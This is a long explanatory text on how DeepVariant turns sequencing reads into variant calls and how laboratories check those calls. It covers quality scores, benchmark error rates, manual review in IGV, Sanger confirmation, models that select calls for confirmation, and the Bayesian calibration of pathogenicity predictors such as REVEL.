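A scientist who doubts a call can start by examining what the software did with that patient's reads. DeepVariant is a good caller to study because its code is public and its developers have published experiments on it. They began work in 2015 and released the first open version in late 2017. According to Google's DeepVariant blog, they reasoned that if biologists can judge a variant from an image of the reads, a program that classifies images might be able to as well.

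The software first finds candidate sites and draws an image of the reads at each one. A neural network then turns each image into three probabilities, and a final program turns the probabilities into a genotype and writes the output file.

### Candidate sites and pileup images

DeepVariant first searches the aligned reads for differences from the reference. If the share of reads with a particular difference exceeds a minimum, the site becomes a candidate. Google keeps this step very sensitive because the network can reject a false candidate later but can't recover a site that never reaches it. The minimum is higher for indels (short insertions and deletions) in PacBio's long reads than in Illumina's short ones, because a low minimum would let through a very large number of false indels from PacBio data.

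The girl's site qualifies easily, since 16 of its 34 reads have the A.

Each image has 100 rows and 221 columns, one column for each base, with the candidate in the centre. Five rows repeat the reference sequence, and the other 95 have room for one read each. The girl's 34 reads leave 61 of those rows empty. The image also has six layers, called channels, just as a colour photograph has red, green and blue layers. In total, the image holds 132,600 numbers for one site.

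| Channel | What the shade stands for | The girl's site |
|---|---|---|
| Read base | The letter at each position of the read | 18 G and 16 A in the central column |
| Base quality | The machine's confidence in each letter | High for nearly all letters |
| Mapping quality | How well the whole read fits this place in the reference | High for all 34 reads |
| Strand | The strand of DNA to which the read aligns | A mixture of both |
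| Read supports variant | Whether the read has the candidate change | 16 reads do, 18 do not |
| Base differs from reference | A match or mismatch at each position | 16 mismatches in the central column |

A scientist could look up all of this in a viewer. Some versions add channels, such as one for DNA fragment length in Illumina data.

### From an image to three probabilities

The network is a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds strongly where a particular local pattern appears. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The last layer outputs the probabilities of zero, one and two copies of the variant. For one easy site, Google gives the output as 0.0000002, 0.99999964 and 0.00000015, which the final program records as one copy.

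The filters come from training, in which the software compares the network's output with the correct genotype for each image and adjusts the filters to reduce the error. The correct genotypes come from the Genome in a Bottle Consortium (GIAB), a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that has sequenced a few people's DNA by many methods. Google trained its models on about 13 million to 570 million images, depending on the type of data.

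The trained network is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same probabilities and a laboratory can reproduce a call exactly. The laboratory could in principle list every multiplication behind the call, but the list would be useless to a reviewer. Newer releases can put a smaller model in front of the main network to call the easy sites, and NVIDIA offers this as an option in its accelerated version of DeepVariant. When both models are in use, a laboratory has to know which one made a call in order to explain it.

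### What a quality score of 31 means

The output is a VCF file with a line for each variant, including a genotype quality on the same Phred scale as base quality. In one published example, the network assigned a probability of 0.999207 to the genotype with one copy of the variant. The probability of any other genotype was therefore 1 − 0.999207 = 0.000793, which gives a genotype quality of −10 log₁₀(0.000793), or about 31.

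If the network's probabilities are accurate, about 1 in 1,260 genotypes with this score is wrong. The risk for a single variant is small, but a genome with 4.5 million variants, all with this score, would contain about 3,600 wrong genotypes. The score also combines errors of different importance. In the example, the network assigns a probability of 0.000719 to the person having no copy of the variant and 0.000074 to her having two. The first error would mean reporting a variant she doesn't have, while the second would affect only the number of copies reported.

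The score is reliable only if the image accurately represents the patient's DNA. The network can learn to discount misplaced reads if their mapping quality is low. But Li (2025), in *Finding easy regions for short-read variant calling from pangenome data*, points out that some people carry an extra copy of a stretch of DNA that occurs only once in the reference. Reads from the extra copy then match only one place in the reference, so their mapping quality can be high even though they are misplaced, and the network could give a false variant a very high probability.

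Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026), in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, used DeepVariant's calls from long reads to rebuild the genome of HG002, a man whose DNA is a standard test sample, and compared the result with his nearly complete true sequence. They masked every position with a genotype quality below 10, then repeated this with thresholds of 20, 30 and 40. Raising the threshold from 10 to 40 roughly halved the error rate. At 40, with the usual reference, 41.1 wrong single letters and 50.6 indel errors per million bases remained. A quality of 40 allows for 100 errors per million. Because 40 was the lowest score kept, the error rate should have been further below 100 than the observed total of about 92. Some of these errors may come from the reference, or from the program that sorted the variants between the two parental copies, rather than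 from DeepVariant.

DeepVariant also makes large errors. Google published ten difficult sites from the roughly 0.2% where the model's call was wrong or its confidence was below 90%. The model called the right genotype at four of them. At one site it reported two copies of a variant that was absent, and at another it missed both copies of a variant that was present.

### Three images for one site

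The probability of 0.999207 comes from a site on chromosome 3 where the person has two different variants, one on each parental copy. Where the reference has T, one copy has TAC and the other has TACAC. Three versions of the sequence allow six possible genotypes, but the network can only output "none, one or two".

For a site with two candidate variants, TAC and TACAC, DeepVariant makes three images. They differ only in the "supports variant" channel, which marks reads with TAC in the first image, TACAC in the second, and either in the third. Google gives the nine resulting probabilities, three per image.

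| Variant marked in the image | No copy | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0.000719 | 0.999207 | 0.000074 |
| TACAC | 0.000222 | 0.999520 | 0.000258 |
| Either | 0.000014 | 0.000112 | 0.999874 |

Only a genotype with one copy of TAC and one of TACAC fits all three answers, which were one copy of TAC, one copy of TACAC, and two copies when either allele counts. Multiplying the three matching probabilities for each genotype shows how clear the result is. One copy of each gets 0.999207 × 0.999520 × 0.999874 = 0.9986. The next most probable genotype, two copies of TACAC, would match the answers no TAC, two TACAC and two of either, and gets 0.000719 × 0.000258 × 0.999874, or about 0.0000002.

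This multiplication is only an illustration. It treats the images as independent although they show the same reads, and DeepVariant combines the probabilities differently. According to Google Research's *Improving the Accuracy of Genomic Analysis with DeepVariant 1.0* (2020), version 1.0 replaced the hand-written rules for this step with a small neural network.

The choice of method hardly affects the genotype here, but it changes the quality score a lot. If we subtract the product of 0.9986 from 1 and treat the remainder as doubt, the quality is about 28. If we rescale the six products to add up to 1, it is about 65. A reviewer comparing quality scores between sites should know that a site with three versions of the sequence went through an extra step.

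### Removing channels

To find out which channels matter, Google trained new models, separate from the DeepVariant that laboratories download. Some each lacked one of the six channels, others each had only one channel, and one was trained on completely blank images. Google trained them all using the usual Illumina data and tested them on HG003, the father of HG002.

Google reports the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of calls that are correct) with recall (the share of real variants that the caller finds): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

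Most removals did little harm, except that removing the "supports variant" channel clearly lowered the score for indels. At the chromosome 3 site, for example, the three images are identical without that channel, so the network gives the same three probabilities each time, and no combination of them can produce "one, one, two". The single-letter score fell much less because genotypes with two different variants make up only 0.1% of HG003's single-letter variants, compared with 7.8% of his indels.

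The released DeepVariant model may rely heavily on a channel even if a model retrained without it does well, because the retrained model could learn to get the same information from other channels. For instance, a mismatch with the reference appears in both the "read base" and "base differs from reference" channels, so a model can lose either and still do well. The experiment therefore measures which information is available in only one channel.

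The model given blank images still reached an F1 of 0.52, because it called one copy of the variant at every candidate site, and one copy is the most common genotype in the training data. Models given a single channel of base quality, mapping quality or strand did much the same with single-letter variants, and they called nearly all two-copy variants as one-copy. This makes sense, since none of these channels shows which reads have the variant.

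But the same models could often distinguish one copy of an indel from two. They could do this for deletions because DeepVariant draws a deletion as a gap in the read, and the gap appears in every channel. For insertions, the models had learned to infer the genotype from the length of the reads in the image. DeepVariant draws only the first inserted base, so a read with a ten-base insertion takes up less room than a read without one. If both of the person's copies have the insertion, more of the reads are short and the average length falls further.

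Google checked this explanation against the models' mistakes. Where a model wrongly genotyped an insertion, the read lengths tended to be misleading, with reads at sites with two copies longer than usual for that genotype. This supports the explanation, although Google did not test whether changing the read lengths changed the calls.

Read length is an unintended clue, a by-product of how DeepVariant draws insertions, and a geneticist would be unlikely to give it as a reason for a genotype. The released model has better evidence available and may make little use of read length. But a network can reach correct calls in ways its developers did not plan, and good accuracy figures would not show this.

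### Looking inside the released network

In *Learning DeepVariant's hidden powers*, Kiraly and Zhou (2024), who work at Google, studied the network's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces when an image passes through it. They recorded the activations of a layer near the middle for many candidate sites, then grouped sites with similar activations using k-means clustering, a standard method. The clustering used no labels, so any biological meaning in the groups had to come from the activations.

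Three of the clusters contained mostly sites where reads are hard to place, and they differed in sequencing depth. This suggested long interspersed nuclear elements (LINEs), stretches of about 6,000 bases that have copied themselves around the genome. Kiraly and Zhou found that known LINEs accounted for 83.9%, 70.3% and 43.9% of the sites in three clusters. Together these clusters held 61.3% of all the LINE sites in the data. Another clustering method gave similar results.

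Kiraly and Zhou also noticed six sites in one cluster that looked like mosaic variants, which arise after conception and are present in only some cells. DeepVariant is designed to find inherited variants, and its training labels do not mark mosaic ones. They added 42 known mosaic variants from another person and repeated the analysis, and all 42 fell into the same cluster as the first six. In a second analysis, which combined six layers and used more clusters, 41 of the 42 fell into one smaller cluster.

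The network evidently arranges sites by features that nobody labelled. The LINE result is less surprising than it sounds because a LINE has many near-copies, which affect mapping quality and depth, and both are visible in the image. The network may respond to those two properties without representing LINEs as such. The mosaic result is harder to judge because Kiraly and Zhou don't give the number of ordinary variants in the same cluster. If there were thousands, membership in it would be weak evidence that a variant is mosaic.

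Neither result explains a single patient's call. If the activations for the girl's variant fell into a cluster rich in LINEs, she would learn that her site resembles other hard-to-map sites, only some of which DeepVariant calls correctly. The study does not connect the clusters to the three probabilities. Kiraly and Zhou didn't alter the activations to see whether a genotype changed. They also observed that some clusters in one layer disappear in later ones, so the network may discard such information before the final output. They call their finding preliminary and hope such work will eventually help explain why DeepVariant did or did not make a call.

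Explaining one call requires a method that works on one image. *High-Resolution Interpretable Classification of Artifacts versus Real Variants* (Domenico, Asimomitis and colleagues, 2023) maps the influential pixels in DeepVariant's images, but for a different network that the researchers trained on preserved tumour tissue.

### Errors per genome

Hansen and colleagues note that the best callers now approach an F1 of 0.999 on the usual benchmarks. At that score, a caller that correctly finds 4 million variants makes 2 × 4,000,000 × (1/0.999 − 1), or about 8,000, false and missed calls in total. Vendors report similar figures. Sentieon's *DNAscope Pangenome ILMN Datasheet* (2026) gives 6,000 to 10,000 errors per genome for the company's own caller, most of them missed single-letter variants.

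These figures depend on which parts of the genome are tested. GIAB's widely used benchmark, version 4.2.1, leaves out both sex chromosomes and 12% of the other chromosomes in HG002, mostly because GIAB could not establish the correct variants there, but a patient's genome includes those parts. Li puts the usual error rate below 0.5% inside such trusted regions and closer to 5% across the whole genome. For 5 million variants, those rates correspond to fewer than 25,000 errors and roughly 250,000 errors, respectively.

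A newer benchmark, T2T-Q100, covers much more of HG002's genome. *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant* (Asri, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares several callers on it and also tests some of them against the Platinum Pedigree, a benchmark built from a large family's genomes.

| Caller | Reads | Benchmark | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVariant | Illumina | T2T-Q100 | 125,309 |
| DRAGEN 4.3 | Illumina | T2T-Q100 | 73,745 |
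| DeepVariant with a pangenome | Element | T2T-Q100 | 56,347 |
| DeepVariant | Illumina | Platinum Pedigree | 223,913 |
| DRAGEN 4.3 | Illumina | Platinum Pedigree | 211,393 |

DRAGEN is Illumina's own software, and Element is a rival maker of sequencing machines. In the top row, DeepVariant had a precision of 99.32% and a recall of 97.91%. These rates imply roughly 95,000 missed variants and 30,000 false calls, so a reviewer who checks every call in the file can find at most a quarter of the errors.

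The comparison comes partly from Google's own staff, and the pangenome version was trained partly on HG002. It still made up to 6.4% fewer errors than ordinary DeepVariant on chromosome 16, which Asri and colleagues kept out of the training, so its advantage doesn't come only from data it had already seen. Its lead over DRAGEN also comes partly from Element's reads, since ordinary DeepVariant made only 61,796 errors with the same reads and alignment.

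### Where the errors concentrate

Segmental duplications, long stretches of DNA that occur more than once in nearly identical form, are among the worst places for variant calling. Even with a pangenome and Illumina reads, DeepVariant had a recall of only 93.76% there, missing about one variant in sixteen. The true recall may be lower, because the T2T-Q100 benchmark covers only 12.2 million of the reference's 63.4 million bases of duplications that are more than 99% identical.

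The letters in a repetitive run such as AAAAAAAAAA are hard to count, so indel calls are less reliable there than calls of single-letter changes. Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Small variant benchmark from a complete assembly of X and Y chromosomes*, list long runs of one letter and tandem repeats among the variants that are still difficult even to benchmark. Accuracy also depends on the sequencing machine. *Leveraging ONT move table values for signal aware variant calling* tested four callers on Oxford Nanopore's long reads. All exceeded an F1 of 99% for single-letter variants at a depth of 20 or more, but the best score for indels was 88.7%, at a depth of 50.

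A pangenome, a collection of many people's sequences, helps in duplicated regions because the network can compare the patient's reads with 88 other versions of the same stretch. In one comparison, Asri and colleagues found that using a pangenome corrected 9,272 single-letter errors but introduced 5,497 new ones. Some of the new errors were false calls of variants that are common in the collection. They expect this problem to affect people with African ancestry more, because larger ancestral populations retain more versions of each sequence. Using a pangenome also makes a call harder to explain, because the call now depends partly on other people's DNA.

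Errors are less of a problem for rare disease than the totals suggest, because many fall in repetitive DNA outside genes. Li used 472 genomes to map "easy" regions, where a read of 151 bases fits only one place. These regions hold 92.2% of protein-coding sequence and 96.3% of the pathogenic variants in ClinVar, a public database of classified variants. The ClinVar figure is probably too high, because laboratories can submit only the variants they have found, and most have looked with short reads.

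Li's map is public and does not depend on any caller, so a laboratory can use it to mark each call as inside or outside the easy regions. If the girl's variant lies outside them, the scientist has a reason to doubt the call even if its quality score is high.

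## Checking a call against the reads and with a second test

A scientist who doubts a call can look at the reads herself, usually in the Integrative Genomics Viewer (IGV). The program draws each read as a bar under the reference sequence and highlights every letter that differs from the reference. If the reads are inconclusive, the laboratory can test the DNA again by another method.

### Inspecting the pileup

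*Standard operating procedure for somatic variant refinement of tumor sequencing data* (Barnell, Ronning and colleagues, 2018) gives detailed instructions for this kind of review. The procedure is for tumour variants, but much of it also works for inherited ones.

The reviewer first makes sure that IGV shows the right position in the right version of the genome, and sorts the reads so that those with the variant come first. She then counts the reads that have the variant. An inherited variant should appear in about half of the reads if the person has one copy, and in nearly all of them if the person has two. She also checks that IGV is showing every read, because it can display only a subset to save time. In a subset, a variant with reads in both directions can appear to have them in only one, and a variant found in only a few reads can be missing.

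Next she judges the quality of the reads with the variant. IGV draws a letter faintly if its base quality is low, and makes a whole read translucent if it fits more than one place in the genome equally well. Real variants usually appear in reads from both strands and at all positions within a read. Misreadings are more common towards the end of a read, so Barnell and colleagues distrust a variant that appears only in the last ten bases. They also look for short DNA fragments, because the machine often reads a fragment from both ends, and the two reads of a short fragment overlap, so one molecule can look like two pieces of evidence.

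Finally, she zooms out to look for other mismatches on the same reads, a nearby insertion or deletion, or a repeat in the reference. The table uses invented numbers to compare the girl's variant with a false call elsewhere in her genome.

| What the reviewer checks | The girl's variant | A false call |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 34 reads | 36 reads |
| Reads with the variant | 16 (47%) | 8 (22%) |
| Direction of those reads | 9 forward, 7 reverse | 8 forward, none reverse |
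| Base quality of the changed letter | 33 to 38 | 12 to 19 |
| Mapping quality | 60 in all 16 | 60 in five, below 20 in three |
| Position within the read | Spread along the whole length | Within 7 bases of the end in all 8 |
| Surrounding sequence | No repeat | Next to a run of twelve Ts |
| The parents' reads | Variant in 0 of 31 and 0 of 37 | Same change at the ends of 5 and 6 reads |

If the false call were a real variant on one of her two copies, the chance of seeing it in eight or fewer of 36 reads would be about 6 in 10,000. The chance of eight reads all running in the same direction is 1 in 128. The parents' reads are the best evidence, because a fault that depends on the sequence tends to recur in other people's samples.

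Some of these signs are much more reliable than others. *VariFAST* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes software that marks them automatically and tests it on data from four people whose variants are known. Among the 31,038 calls with a single warning sign, the share missing from the list of known variants was 96% for low mapping quality, 88% for a low share of reads, 55% for reads that had other mismatches in common, 25% for a nearby repeat, and 13% for reads that nearly all ran in one direction. Since 18% of all the calls in the data were missing from the list, one-sided reads alone were no reason for extra suspicion.

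The figure for low mapping quality may be too high because Zhang and colleagues counted every call missing from the list as false, even though such lists leave out many regions where reads are hard to place.

A low share of reads can also mislead. *A machine learning model to determine the accuracy of variant calls* (Van den Akker, Mishne and colleagues, 2018) describes a variant in *ATM*, a gene linked to cancer risk, that appeared in only about 25% of 175 reads. A second test found the variant at about the same level, so a reviewer who required a share close to half would have rejected a real finding.

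### How well people do it

Experienced reviewers can review about 70 to 100 variants an hour, according to Ainscough's 2017 dissertation, *Knowledge Driven Approaches and Machine Learning*. He expects clinical work to be slower because mistakes have worse consequences. At 100 an hour, reviewing the 5 million variants in one genome would take 50,000 hours, so people inspect only a shortlist.

*Validation of genetic variants from NGS data using deep convolutional neural networks* (Vaisband, Schubert and colleagues, 2023) cites an accuracy of about 94.1% for reviewers who follow the procedure of Barnell and colleagues. Written instructions seem to help reviewers. When four people classified tumour variants before and after reading the procedure, their accuracy, judged by a second round of sequencing, rose by 16.7% on average, and their agreement with one another rose by 12.7%.

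Even so, reviewers often can't decide. Ainscough collected 41,000 tumour variants that people at his institute had reviewed, which he estimates took them 585 hours. They had marked 26% of the variants as ambiguous. He trained models to predict the reviewers' verdicts, and Vaisband and colleagues point out that the reviewer's identity was one of the most useful inputs in this line of work. This suggests that the verdict depended partly on who reviewed the variant. But reviewers may also have worked on different projects, in which case their identity could indicate a type of tumour or a batch of poor data.

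The models also recovered several variants relevant to treatment that reviewers had mistakenly rejected, which raised the number of such variants by 6.1%.

The largest group of reviewers worked on SEQC2, a sequencing quality project led by the FDA. In *Extend the benchmarking indel set by manual review* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024), 42 people reviewed 604 possible insertions and deletions from cancer cell lines. At least four calling programs had found each candidate, in at least 20% of the reads. Two or three people judged each candidate in each dataset without knowing the cell line. By majority, they accepted 509 candidates, rejected 20 and left 75 (12%) unresolved. In a second round, reviewers compared the unresolved candidates across all the cell lines and repeat experiments, and three judges then made the final decisions. The final set contained 516 accepted variants.

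Gong and colleagues did not retest the variants by another method, so their study measures consensus rather than accuracy. Still, their results suggest that agreement between callers is not proof that a variant is real. The reviewers rejected some candidates that all four programs had accepted, and programs that analyse the same reads can make the same mistake.

Most of these figures come from tumours, where a real variant may appear in only 5% of the reads. The girl's variant appears in about half of her reads, so it should be easier to judge. But reviewers get tired, so Barnell and colleagues recommend hour-long sessions with breaks between them. They also warn that a reviewer's standards can shift as she gets used to a particular tumour.

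### What inspection can't show

Reviewers normally start from the list of calls, so they don't look at a variant that the caller missed, even if the reads show it clearly.

*Benchmarking and improving the performance of variant-calling pipelines with RecallME* describes a program that checks the reads for evidence of each missed variant. It uses a list of known variants to find the places to check, and such a list exists for reference samples but not for patients.

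A scientist can sometimes use a patient's symptoms to decide where to look for a variant that the caller missed. If a child seems to have a recessive disease, which requires a faulty copy from each parent, and the caller has found only one variant in the relevant gene, a scientist can scroll through the rest of the gene for another. Robinson, Thorvaldsdottir and Mesirov (2026), in *igv-reports*, cite a 2022 case in which visual inspection revealed a disease-causing variant in *PKD1*, a kidney disease gene, that the caller had missed. This is practical for a few genes, but not for all 20,000.

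Misplaced reads are a harder problem, because reads from an extra copy that the reference lacks can have perfect mapping quality. Suppose that one of the girl's chromosomes has such a copy, with an A where the normal gene has a G. Three copies supply reads instead of two, so the depth rises from 34 to about 51, and about 17 reads have the A. A careful reviewer might notice that this is a third of the reads, rather than the half expected from a real variant. But if both chromosomes have the extra copy, the depth is about 68 and half of the reads have the A, as they would with a real variant. The only sign of the error is then the high depth, which can have many other causes.

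Faults from DNA preparation can look just as convincing. Vaisband and colleagues describe false tumour variants that a reviewer can recognise only by opening unrelated samples that went through the same preparation. A doctor with one patient's file doesn't have those samples, so a laboratory that processes many has to do this check.

The viewer may also show different evidence from what the caller used. Suppose a child has lost six bases from one copy of a gene, and 15 of 30 reads come from that copy. In nine of the 15, the deletion is near the middle of the read, and the alignment software marks a gap. In the other six, it is so close to the end that the software aligns the last few bases to the wrong part of the reference and shows mismatches instead. The reviewer sees a deletion in 30% of the reads and mismatches at the ends of some others. Many callers, including DeepVariant and the older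 HaplotypeCaller, realign the reads around such a site before making a call, and may count all 15 as supporting the deletion. Both programs can save the realigned reads, but only if the laboratory turns on that option.

Gong and colleagues often met this problem. Their reviewers shifted misaligned reads by eye and recovered deletions and insertions that would otherwise have been lost. Software could repair some of the alignments, but it could not repair many others. An ordinary IGV view also doesn't show the sequences from other people that a pangenome caller uses.

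Short reads are worst at detecting large changes. A 150-base read can't contain a 1,000-base insertion, for example. In *dicast*, Alavi, Moeinzadeh and colleagues (2026) sequenced nine patients with several technologies to list their structural variants (changes of at least 50 bases). Methods based on short reads found fewer than half of the deletions and fewer than 10% of the insertions. The list had an average of 13,570 insertions per patient, so these methods missed more than 12,000 per patient on average.

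To check a structural variant call, a reviewer needs different clues from those for a single-letter change. The read depth may fall by half across a deletion, and the two reads from one fragment may lie too far apart on the reference. Alavi and colleagues wrote a viewer called *cuban* to show these clues together, and used it to check 11,511 variants by hand. They describe manual inspection of structural variants as a key bottleneck in diagnosis.

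### Testing the DNA again

Orthogonal confirmation means testing a call with a second method that is prone to different errors. The usual choice is Sanger sequencing, which is older and slower. The laboratory makes many copies of a few hundred bases around the variant, using primers (short pieces of synthetic DNA that stick to either side of it). A machine then reads the copies together and draws a coloured peak for each base. At the girl's site, it would draw two overlapping peaks, one for G and one for A.

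Sanger sequencing doesn't depend on placing millions of short reads, so it exposes many alignment errors, but it can fail in other ways. For example, if the girl has another variant where a primer should bind, the laboratory may copy only one of her two versions of the gene and could miss a real variant. Van den Akker and colleagues guarded against this by testing at least two different stretches of DNA before accepting that a variant was absent.

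The second test can also repeat the original error. If the primers stick equally well to a gene and to an extra copy of it, the laboratory copies both, and the machine again shows a G and an A. The test then appears to confirm a variant that the gene itself does not have. To avoid this, the laboratory has to place its primers where the two copies differ.

Long reads can solve this problem if they extend past the repeated stretch into DNA that occurs only once. They are also the better check for large changes. Alavi and colleagues found that long reads detected structural variants about equally well in repetitive and ordinary regions, while short reads lost about half their ability to detect them in some kinds of repeat. But some long-read machines are a weak check on a small deletion in a run of one letter, so the choice of test should depend on the error the laboratory suspects.

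Retesting DNA from the same tube can't reveal that someone swapped two tubes before the first test, so using a new blood sample for the second test gives some extra protection.

### Models that select calls for confirmation

Confirming every reported variant takes time and money, and laboratories learn nothing new from most of the tests. Several groups have therefore trained models to pick out the doubtful calls.

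Van den Akker and colleagues at the testing company Color Genomics used Sanger sequencing to check 7,179 calls from a test of 30 cancer-risk genes. Sanger sequencing did not confirm 513 of them (7%). To catch all of these false calls using only the caller's quality score, the company would have had to confirm about a third of its variants. A model that also used factors such as the share of reads showing the variant, the read depth and nearby runs of one DNA letter selected 557 calls (8%) for confirmation, which included all 513 false calls and 44 real variants.

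The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a scientist can see which inputs led it to flag a call as doubtful. One of the 44 real variants lay beside a long run of a single DNA letter in the gene *MSH2*. The model was wrong to flag this variant, but the run was a good reason to test it.

The perfect record warrants some caution, because the company chose a strict cut-off to let no false call through, and 513 examples are too few to rule out a miss rate of about 0.6%.

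Holt, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Sanger confirmation testing through false positive prediction algorithms*, obtained many more false calls by sequencing five people from the Genome in a Bottle project, one of them three times, and comparing the calls with the known variants. One calling program alone produced more than 24 million true calls and 137,000 false ones. They trained a separate model for each type of variant and genotype, using the quality measures in the VCF file. To imitate a new patient, they repeatedly trained on all the samples but one and tested on the one left out. They accepted a model only if the proportion of false calls it caught was at least 99% even at two standard deviations below its average, and they aimed for 99.5%.

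| Type of call | False calls caught | True calls flagged for a needless test |
|---|---|---|
| Single-letter change, one copy | 99.58% | 12.20% |
| Single-letter change, two copies | 99.75% | 17.40% |
| Insertion or deletion, one copy | 99.68% | 43.41% |
| Insertion or deletion, two copies | 99.50% | 55.16% |
| Two different insertions or deletions at one site | 99.60% | 54.22% |

No model passed for sites with two different single-letter changes, probably because there were only 45 false calls to learn from. The laboratory confirms every call at these sites. Holt and colleagues tested the models on the protein-coding regions of two new people and caught 331 of 332 false calls.

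In practice, the laboratory always confirms a variant that may explain the patient's illness, and any additional finding that a doctor would act on, so the girl's variant would get a Sanger test whatever the model predicted. The laboratory uses the models only to choose which other results to confirm, such as carrier status and likely response to drugs. For these results, confirmation fell by 85% for single-letter changes and 75% for insertions and deletions, and the laboratory's total use of Sanger sequencing fell by 71%.

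In a check of 232 earlier results, Sanger sequencing failed to confirm two, and the models flagged both. If about 1 in 116 selected variants is false and the models miss 1 in 200 of those, an unconfirmed false call would reach a report roughly once in 23,000 variants. But this estimate rests on only two false calls, so the true risk could easily be several times higher. That miss rate also applies only to the 80% to 90% of the genome where the project had established the correct variants. Nobody knows the rate in the rest, which includes many of the places where callers do worst.

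### When one model checks another

Similar models exist for large variants. The *dicast* model of Alavi and colleagues uses more than 100 features of each possible structural variant, including the pattern of the surrounding reads, to separate likely real variants from errors. In three groups of patients with rare diseases, it kept all the disease-causing variants and removed a large share of the false calls. However, it can only classify candidates that other software or a population catalogue supplies, and it can't recover a variant that left no trace in the short reads.

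Such models have not replaced human review. Robinson and colleagues cite 2023 joint recommendations from two American professional bodies on confirming inherited variants. In 2026, Arseneau and colleagues still call manual review essential because automatic quality checks can let false calls through.

A model that selects calls for confirmation is a weaker check than a second test, because it uses the same reads and often the caller's own output. If reads from an extra copy of a gene make a false call look high-quality, the model receives the same misleading numbers. A high overall detection rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a caller makes 1,000 false calls, ten of them caused by extra copies that the reference lacks. A model that flags the other 990 but only five of those ten still catches 99.5% of the false calls, although it misses half of the errors that are hardest for a person to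 see.

Models trained on human verdicts have a related weakness. The neural network of Vaisband and colleagues performed about as well as trained researchers, but researchers' judgements were also the standard used to score it. Where the researchers make the same mistakes, the network can score well by repeating them.

A laboratory may also miss the model's mistakes if it confirms only the calls that the model flags, because it never tests the others. It can send a random sample of the unflagged calls for Sanger sequencing, but 300 confirmed variants in a row would only show that the error rate is probably below 1%. A sample of that size can reveal a serious failure, such as a model that no longer works after a software update, but it can't verify an error rate of one in thousands. Software differences also led Holt and colleagues to train separate models for each calling program, since the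 programs calculate their quality measures differently.

### Who can check a call

The laboratory that holds the reads can best check a call because it can open them in IGV, compare them with other samples from the same batch, and retest the DNA. A laboratory that receives only a VCF file can see the depth and quality scores, but has to ask for the reads before it can inspect the pileup.

The girl's paediatrician could, in principle, look at the reads too. The *igv-reports* program of Robinson and colleagues saves the reads around each variant in a file that opens in a web browser without the original data. A report on 1,000 variants took about 100 megabytes, so a report on a single variant would fit in an e-mail. Genomics England's *Cancer genome analysis guide* also covers displaying tumour data through an online portal, web pages and IGV.

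Even with access to the reads, a paediatrician who opens such a file once a year is unlikely to know that reads in one direction are often harmless, or that a perfect-looking pileup can come from an extra copy of the gene. She will usually learn more by asking the laboratory whether and how it confirmed the variant. If the result is negative, she can ask which parts of the suspected genes the test covered poorly, and whether it could have found a large deletion or insertion there.

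## Turning a pathogenicity score into weighed evidence

Once Sanger sequencing has confirmed the girl's variant, the scientist still has to judge whether it causes disease. Part of the evidence is an effect score of 0.93, which we can suppose comes from REVEL. REVEL's scale only ranks variants from less to more suspicious, so the score does not mean a 93% probability of disease. Before a laboratory can weigh the score against other evidence, someone has to calibrate it by finding out how often variants with similar scores turn out to be pathogenic.

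Two other common predictors, MutPred2 and AlphaMissense, also score missense variants from 0 to 1. MutPred2 was trained on variants linked to disease, while Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense was trained on protein sequences and data on how common variants are in the population.

In the classification, a high score counts as evidence that the variant is pathogenic (code PP3), and a low score counts as evidence that it is benign (code BP4). A score in between gets neither code and adds no points.

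Under the 2015 framework, a laboratory could use these codes only if all the predictors it consulted agreed, and only at the weakest strength, worth one point. Laboratories often relied on cut-offs suggested by the predictors' developers. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) checked the cut-offs of three popular predictors, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD. They found that scores at the cut-offs did not justify even one point, whether the predictors were used singly or together. A CADD score of 20, which laboratories took as a sign of damage, was moderate evidence for a benign effect. About 65% of the rare variants in their gnomAD data counted as damaging by that cut-off, although they estimated that only about 4% were pathogenic.

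### How points change a probability

The modern use of PP3 and BP4 rests on Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). The prior is the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence occurs with pathogenic variants divided by how often it occurs with benign ones. If 60% of pathogenic variants and 10% of benign ones score within a range, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 6.

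Tavtigian and colleagues (2018) applied this rule to the ACMG/AMP framework in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines as a Bayesian classification framework*. They assumed a prior of 10% and gave very strong evidence a likelihood ratio of 350. Strong evidence has the square root of 350, or 18.7, moderate evidence the fourth root, 4.33, and supporting evidence the eighth root, 2.08. If very strong evidence is worth 8 points, n points correspond to a likelihood ratio of 350^(n/8). Points can be added because multiplying likelihood ratios adds their exponents.

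Suppose a score earns 4 points, which multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 18.7. A prior of 10% means odds of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111, which rise to 2.08, or a probability of about 68%. If the prior is only 4.4%, the odds rise from 0.046 to 0.86, or a probability of about 46%, so the variant is still slightly more likely to be harmless than pathogenic.

The 10% prior came from laboratories' experience with patients. Pejaver and colleagues instead estimated the share of rare missense variants in gnomAD that are pathogenic, counting only genes linked to disease. Their program repeatedly picked a known pathogenic variant and removed the most similar variant from the gnomAD set. The matches were close while the set still contained pathogenic variants, but suddenly became worse once the pathogenic variants ran out. The share of variants removed by that point gave the estimate of 4.41%.

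With this lower prior, the old likelihood ratios are too weak for the categories. Six points should make a variant at least 90% likely to be pathogenic, but from a prior of 4.41% they would make it only about 79% likely. Pejaver and colleagues therefore raised the constant from 350 to 1,124, which raised the likelihood ratio required for each number of points.

| Points | Ratio needed with a 10% prior | Probability from this evidence alone | Ratio needed with a 4.41% prior | Probability from this evidence alone |
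|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 19% | 2.41 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 32% | 5.79 | 21% |
| 4 | 18.7 | 68% | 33.5 | 61% |
| 8 | 350 | 97% | 1,124 | 98% |

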